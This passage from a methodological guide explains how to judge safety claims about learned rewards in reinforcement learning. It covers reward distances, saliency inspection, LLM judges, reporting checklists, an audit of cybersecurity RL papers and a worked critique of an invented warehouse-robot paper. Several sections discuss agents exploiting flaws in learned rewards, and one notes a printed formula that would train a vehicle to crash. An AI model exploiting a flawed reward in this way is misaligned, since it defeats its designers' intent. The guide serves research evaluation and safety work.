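to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole episode these additions cancel out, apart from a term that depends on the starting state (and one for the final state, which is normally set to zero). A robot that gets extra reward for approaching the delivery point and loses it again for moving away has the same best policy as before.

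Such a distance can detect a learned reward that fits the comparisons but has the wrong shape elsewhere, and computing it takes far less time than training agents. It has three weaknesses as a substitute for them:

- It needs the true reward, so, as Michaud and colleagues point out, EPIC reveals little about a reward learned from real human labels.
- EPIC averages over a set of transitions that the user chooses. A flaw in a corner that this set rarely includes barely changes the result.
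- It leaves out the learner. Shang and colleagues show that a reward can rank all policies correctly and still slow training down, while one that ranks some policies wrongly may do no harm.

Because of the last weakness, a distance can make a learned reward look worse than it is, as well as better. In McKinney and colleagues' smaller gridworld, the learned reward moved further from the true reward, but new agents did about as well as before. A paper that reports a distance should state which transitions the distance covers and claim similarity only for those transitions.

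### Looking inside the reward

Michaud and colleagues tried to find flaws by examining the reward network itself. They first made saliency maps, which show how strongly the reward responds to a small change in each part of the input. If a map suggests that the network relies on the wrong feature of the input, researchers can test this with hand-made inputs. Michaud and colleagues did so for the gridworld reward that depended on whether the goal block was missing.

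Researchers blurred one region of the screen at a time in Atari games and recorded the change in the network's predicted reward. In Breakout, the network responded mainly to the ball. In Seaquest, it responded mainly to the score display, so it could predict a reward from a change in the digits. This shortcut doesn't work in Breakout because the score display updates one step too late.

Michaud and colleagues trained policies on the Breakout and Seaquest rewards, and the results did not match these maps, in which the Breakout reward looks sound and the Seaquest reward looks broken.

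| Game | Return after training on true reward | Return after training on learned reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The Seaquest reward, which had the suspicious map, did at least as well relative to the true reward as the one with the reassuring map. This doesn't show that it is better, because shares of game scores are a rough way to compare two games. But someone who had only the maps would have expected the Seaquest reward to do much worse.

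Inspection is therefore good at finding and explaining a specific flaw but poor at estimating how much that flaw affects a policy. It also can't establish that a reward has no flaws, because researchers test only the inputs they think of. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods could create a false sense of security.

When a judge explains its verdicts, researchers can also check its reasons. Lai and colleagues checked whether each judgement gave the same reasons as a reference judgement. A stronger language model had written most of the references. On one benchmark, 59% of the correct verdicts by the judge that led to the collapse had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for the other judge. They then scored judges by the share of verdicts that were correct for sound reasons. This score correlated with the quality of the trained policies at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for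 plain accuracy.

This is promising, but the correlations come from a small set of judges, including some that the researchers had trained to do well on this measure. In one of their own results, ordinary training lowered a 14-billion-parameter judge's score for sound reasoning on all three benchmarks, yet the policy trained with that judge averaged 59.4, compared with 59.1 for the policy trained with the judge before that training. The gap is small, but it is in the opposite direction from what the lower score would predict. A judge's written reasons also may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

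### When leaving out new agents is reasonable

Some papers don't need to train new agents because doing so wouldn't test their claims. A theorem about rewards rests on its proof, so the paper has to state the theorem's assumptions. If it applies the theorem to a real system, it also has to show that the assumptions hold there. For the bound above, that means reporting the smallest probability in the data as well as the average error.

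Authors can also use a counterexample to show that a learned reward is wrong, without training a new agent. They need only a harmful policy that the reward scores higher than a good one, and they can write both policies by hand. This proves that the reward ranks policies wrongly, but not that training would find the harmful policy, so they can claim that the reward "can reward harmful behaviour" but not that it "causes harmful behaviour".

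Papers that introduce a dataset or benchmark can describe how the comparisons were collected, how often labellers agreed, and how accurate various rewards are on the data. They should avoid claiming that a reward fitted to the data will train safe agents, unless this has been tested.

Cost is a weaker reason for not training new agents, because the paper still makes a claim about them without the evidence. Frick and colleagues call full training prohibitively expensive as a routine test of reward models, and they ran it for only nine. Cost is a fair reason for large language models, but it would be a poor one for the warehouse paper, which already reports training five agents on a 10 by 10 grid.

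Authors who can't afford training should estimate its cost and run a cheaper test. Best-of-n sampling is an obvious choice because it needs no training and shows which answers the reward scores highest, but it misses rare exploits. If one in 10,000 of the starting model's answers exploits a flaw in the reward, the exploit will appear in about 0.16% of sets of 16 answers, whereas training could make it the usual answer. Authors can also train a smaller policy, though a larger one might exploit flaws that the smaller one doesn't.

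### Three claims and their corrections

A narrower claim has to appear wherever the broad one would have, including the title and abstract. A limitation stated on the last page does little for someone who has already read "a safe reward" on the first. Each correction in these invented examples states what the authors measured and what they didn't test.

| Overstated | Corrected |
|---|---|
| "The learned reward is safe." | "The learned reward agreed with 94% of 200 held-out comparisons, and the five agents trained alongside it had no collisions in 1,000 test episodes. We trained no new agent on the finished reward, so we do not know how one would behave." |
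| "Our reward model is 95% accurate on safety questions, so models trained on it will refuse harmful requests." | "Our reward model prefers the correct answer to 95% of the benchmark's safety questions. We have not trained a language model on it or tested whether such a model would refuse harmful requests." |
| "The learned reward is nearly identical to the true reward, so maximising it is harmless." | "On the sampler agent's data, the average error was 0.5% of the true reward's range. This is too large for the known bound to guarantee low regret, and we did not measure the error on other data." |

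## Judge a finished paper

Reviewers have to decide from the finished paper alone whether its claim is too broad, and a list of questions helps them notice what is missing. Four existing lists cover some of what a safety claim needs, but each has a different purpose, and only one is compulsory.

### What existing standards require

The compulsory checklist comes from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS (2021) modelled it partly on an earlier reproducibility checklist and on schemes for documenting datasets and models. Authors include their answers with every submission, and NeurIPS rejects any paper that lacks them before it reaches review.

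Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, print all 16 checklist questions with their answers. Several are useful for any experiment, including whether the abstract matches the results, how authors chose the hyperparameters, and which source of variation the error bars capture. Under the guidelines, authors should also disclose whether the whole project, including failed experiments, took more computing than the paper reports, which is close to disclosing discarded runs. But no question concerns safety violations. Eisele and colleagues count their agents' failures during training because their claim is about those failures, and they could have completed the checklist without counting them.

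*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document called a Reward Report for systems already in use, which designers update as they retrain the system or its users change. One of the paper's worked examples is Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. The paper argues that existing descriptions of trained models leave out why the designers chose a learning algorithm, what they expected of it, and what evidence would challenge their assumptions. Safety researchers could borrow the last item by naming, before the experiment, a result that would refute their claim. Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a summary by one of the proposal's co-authors, recommends a Reward Report for any real-world system.

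AMLAS-RL is a method for building a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data and test plans, learning, verification and deployment. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it while they build the system. Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle.

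| Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | Verifiers' 500 general trials | Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal on at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Collide on at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed every general test but missed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage. The passes are also less certain than they look. A success rate of 60.2% over 1,000 trials has a 95% interval from about 57% to 63%. The second requirement seems to apply to every mission, but the table gives averages, and many missions could take more than 20 steps even with an average of 15.5. All the results come from one trained policy, and none of the six stages requires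 repeated training runs or new agents trained on the reward.

The same example shows why reviewers should work through a printed reward formula by hand. The paper sets the collision penalty at −10 and then subtracts it from the reward, so a crash would earn the vehicle 10 points. The low collision rate suggests a misprint, and the code is public, but anyone who rebuilt the experiment from the printed formula would train the vehicle to crash.

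The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) ends its chapter on experiments with 12 questions. They cover the number of seeds, the training budget, the tuning of baselines, confidence intervals and tests under unusual conditions, but not the agent's architecture. One question is whether the paper reports safety violations separately from reward.

Elsewhere in the book, Bista suggests a measure of how heavily a policy relies on its safety layer:

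‖proposed action − executed action‖ / ‖proposed action‖.

If this ratio is still high at deployment, the policy has not learned to stay within the limits and still depends on the layer. A safety claim then applies to the policy and the layer together, and someone who copies only the policy may get a dangerous robot.

| Standard | Who uses it | Agent and problem | Training and runs | Safety results | New agents trained on the reward |
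|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Compulsory for submissions to the conference | Enough detail to reproduce the results | Hyperparameters, error bars, computing | No question | No question |
| Reward Reports | Voluntary, for deployed systems | What the system optimises, and why | Updates after deployment | Effects seen in use | Tracks later versions of the same system |
| AMLAS-RL | Voluntary, for teams building a safety case | The system, its surroundings and the trained model | Training plan and development log, but no repeated runs | Requirements, tests and separate verification | Not required |
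| Textbook checklist | Voluntary, for research papers | Test scenarios, but not the agent's design | Seeds, budget, baselines | Violations, separately from reward | No question |

A paper could meet the requirements of NeurIPS, AMLAS-RL and the textbook and still call a learned reward safe without training any new agent on it. Tracking later versions of a deployed chatbot doesn't replace that test, because a later version usually starts from the earlier one and may never encounter the situations that an untrained agent would.

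### How often papers fall short

In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues audited 66 papers published from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. They began with 1,603 papers, kept those that appeared in well-ranked venues or averaged more than ten citations a year, then screened them for topic, language and length. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 pitfalls. They initially agreed 81.5% of the time, and they chose the milder judgement in ambiguous cases.

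| Pitfall | Papers fully affected | Papers partly affected | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence that training had settled before it stopped | 28 | 19 | 71% |
| Hyperparameters missing | 21 | 24 | 68% |
| Variation between training runs not analysed | 38 | 6 | 67% |
| Hidden information treated as visible to the agent | 20 | 20 | 61% |
| Problem specification unclear | 4 | 35 | 59% |
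| Changing conditions, such as a new attacker, ignored | 23 | 13 | 55% |
| Gains may come from the environment's design, not from learning | 15 | 18 | 50% |
| No good reason to use reinforcement learning | 8 | 21 | 44% |
| Environment too simple | 12 | 15 | 41% |
| Task modelled wrongly | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| Assumptions that cannot hold in practice | 10 | 9 | 29% |

Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8, counting partial cases the same as full ones. Counting only full cases, the average was about three, which is still a lot for influential work. Ignoring variation between training runs was the most common full case by a wide margin.

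McFadden and colleagues also ran experiments to show how much the pitfalls can matter. In one, an agent defends a simulated network of 13 computers, and the best possible score is 0. A defender trained to move before the attacker scored −17.2 when it moved first and −72.7 when the attacker did. Another defender, trained only against an attacker that heads straight for the critical server, scored −19.0 against that attacker and −104.1 against one that tries to take over the whole network on the way.

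A third experiment used agents that search websites for a weakness called SQL injection, which lets an attacker send commands to the site's database. Agents trained only on sites without input filtering found 88.7% of the weaknesses on such sites, but 29.8% on sites with filtering. Training on both kinds of site raised the rate on filtered sites to 41.1%. That improvement is less certain than the other differences, because the confidence intervals for 29.8% and 41.1% overlap.

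One of their demonstrations is weaker. They changed a web-testing agent's observations so that different attacks no longer looked identical to it, and the share of weaknesses it found rose from 75.2% to 85.3%, with 20 runs of each version. They call the improvement significant, but the printed intervals imply a standard error of about 8.6 points for the difference, so the 10.1-point gap could easily be due to chance.

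These papers are about cybersecurity, so their rates may not apply to papers that make safety claims. Missing hyperparameters, vague problem specifications and unexamined variation between runs are common across deep reinforcement learning, so they probably occur in safety papers too, but a changing attacker matters less for a warehouse robot. None of the 11 pitfalls covers reporting violations separately from reward or training new agents on a finished reward, so the audit doesn't estimate how often papers omit these two steps, which matter most here.

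Other evidence suggests that the reporting problem extends beyond cybersecurity. Knox and colleagues typically had to write to the authors before they could reconstruct the rewards in driving papers, and Masters and colleagues found no count of failed runs beside the main score in any of 50 repositories. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe their tests. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older question-and-answer or coding benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models or fully identified the software environment. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so the exact averages deserve little weight, but a second reader would probably also find no cost figures in those eight papers.

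### Do checklists change anything?

A good test of a checklist would compare similar papers written with and without one, scored by readers who don't know which papers used it. McFadden and colleagues' audit covers years before and after NeurIPS introduced its checklist, but it gives one rate per pitfall for the whole period and doesn't compare conferences, so it can't show whether the checklist helped. It does suggest that publishing good advice is not enough, because warnings about too few runs had circulated since at least 2017.

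A common objection is that authors will tick "yes" and carry on as before, and the answers from Eisele and colleagues give it some support. They answer "yes" to the question about error bars, explaining that they used ten seeds and a 99% interval based on the normal approximation. With ten runs the multiplier should be 3.25 instead of the normal 2.58, so their intervals are about a fifth too narrow. The error hardly affects their conclusion, because their main result is a hundredfold reduction in failures, but a reviewer who read only the "yes" would have missed it. They also justify their answers about reproducibility and open code with the same two sentences.

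Yet their written justification revealed the problem, which is a reason to ask for facts instead of ticks. "How many training runs did you make, and how many do you report?" is harder to answer carelessly than "Do you report error bars?" NeurIPS (2022) told authors to name the section that supports each answer. It also advised them to look at the checklist early, so that it could influence the research. This matters a great deal for safety claims, because authors can add a missing learning rate the night before the deadline but not 50 training runs. NeurIPS now invites reviewers to use the answers, which only helps if somebody checks them against the paper.

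### An audit of the warehouse paper

The invented warehouse paper reports five policies, 1,000 test episodes without a collision, and 94% agreement with held-out comparisons. It concludes that "the learned reward is safe". A reviewer can check the paper in the order the authors would have done the work.

The claim is the first thing to judge. It is about a reward, while the behavioural evidence is about five policies, and it names no harm or conditions. It could therefore cover damaged goods, blocked fire exits and warehouses of other shapes, none of which the experiment tested. The sentence should instead name collisions on this grid, a change that requires no new experiments. The wording of the claim also determines how much further work the paper needs. A claim that one particular policy avoids collisions, for example, needs no new agents.

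The paper also lacks an adequate description of the agent and its problem. Readers can't apply the result to any other robot when the agent is described only as "a standard deep RL agent", and without a definition of a collision, the reported zero may be meaningless. Many gridworlds block moves into occupied cells. If this simulator does so, and counts a collision only when two things share a cell, no robot can ever collide. A full paragraph of description would fix most of this. The authors should also run a robot that moves at random through the same 1,000 episodes, which takes minutes. If that robot never collides either, the paper has no safety result. McFadden and colleagues recommend a random policy for a related reason, to separate what the agent learned from what the environment makes possible without learning.

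The paper doesn't report how long the training runs were, which settings the authors tried, how they chose checkpoints or whether they discarded any runs. Without these details, readers can't draw conclusions about the method. If the authors made ten runs and reported the best five, half of the policies that the method produces could be dangerous. The authors can add the missing details from their logs without new training. If they used the test episodes to choose settings or checkpoints, they also need to test on a fresh set of episodes.

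Five runs are also too few to support a claim about the method, because five safe runs leave an upper bound of 45% on the share of runs that are unsafe. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 safe runs in total, so the authors would need 54 more and should commit to that number before they start. If each run takes 20 minutes on one processor core, the extra runs would take 18 hours on a single core, or a little over two hours on eight.

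The labels could cost far more than the computing. A claim about the whole method requires learning a new reward for each run from its own 2,000 comparisons. A program can compare the clips easily, but people working at roughly the rate in Christiano and colleagues' backflip experiment (900 comparisons an hour) would need about 120 hours to label the clips for 54 new rewards. If people have to do the labelling, the easiest honest fix is to keep the five runs and drop the claim about the method.

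The only safety result is the number of collisions. A robot that stands still would score just as well, so the result doesn't show that the robot is safe while working. If the authors saved the policies, they can repeat the tests in minutes and record deliveries, simulator crashes and the worst run. Like the separate verification team in AMLAS-RL, they should also test the robot where it is most likely to fail, for example by starting it in a cell next to the worker. If one policy has no collisions in 250 such episodes, the 95% upper bound on its collision rate from those positions is 1.2%. An agent trained the same way but with no collision penalty in its reward would serve as a positive control.

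Nobody has trained a new agent on the finished reward, and this last gap is the one that leaves the paper's conclusion unsupported. The grid is small enough to start testing the reward without any training. With one worker and a fixed delivery point, there are at most 10,000 arrangements of the robot and the worker, each with five possible actions. A planner therefore needs at most 50,000 outputs from the frozen reward network to compute the best policy under that reward. If this policy drives the robot into the worker, the reward is unsafe for any agent capable enough to find it.

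A pass from the planner would be weaker evidence, because it covers only the best policy at one discount factor, and a real agent will usually learn a slightly worse one. The authors should also train three new agents on each of the five rewards. At 20 minutes each, the 15 runs would take five hours on one core.

### What the paper can conclude

As written, the strongest conclusion the paper supports is roughly this:

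> We recorded no collisions in 1,000 test episodes of five policies, and the learned reward agreed with 94% of the held-out comparisons.

Even an upper bound on these policies' collision rate would be unjustified, because readers don't know whether the episodes started from different positions or whether the simulator can register a collision.

If a program supplies the labels and every repair turns out well, the paper could conclude:

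> We trained 59 agents, each with its own learned reward, on a 10 by 10 grid with one worker who moves at random. Every policy completed at least 90% of its deliveries, and none hit a shelf or the worker in 200 test episodes. With 95% confidence, no more than about 5% of training runs produce a policy that collides in over 1.5% of episodes. A planner's best policy for each of the 59 rewards had no collisions in the same tests, and neither did 15 new agents trained on five of the rewards. We did not test other layouts, several workers or larger networks.

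This is much longer than "the learned reward is safe", and each sentence reports a result that could have been different. If the random robot never collides, or one of the new agents does, the paper has to report that instead.

The table below lists the minimum a paper should report for each kind of claim. A claim about one policy needs less information about training, because the tests measure the frozen policy directly, however it was obtained.

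| Item to report | Policy | Method | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm, the conditions and the safety limit that the claim covers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's inputs, memory and network, and any exploration during tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The test environment, including what counts as a violation and what ends an episode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The learning algorithm, training reward, discount factor and time step | – | Yes | Yes |
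| Training length, hyperparameters and tuning effort, including for baselines | – | Yes | Yes |
| Every training run made, including discarded ones, with its result | – | Yes | Yes |
| Test episodes that played no part in choosing the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An uncertainty interval, and whether it covers episodes, runs or rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Task success beside cost, and the largest violation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
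| Violations during training | – | If the claim covers training | – |
| Tests that start in dangerous situations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A positive control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The treatment of crashes, timeouts and missing answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How often a safety layer changed the agent's actions | If there is one | If there is one | If there is one |
| The source, number and timing of comparisons, or the grader's code and known errors | – | Yes | Yes |
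| New agents trained on the frozen reward, including one more capable than the original | – | – | Yes |
| For a language model, the exact version, prompt template and sampling settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| For a language model, its safety before reinforcement learning | – | Yes | Yes |
| A record of every test episode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
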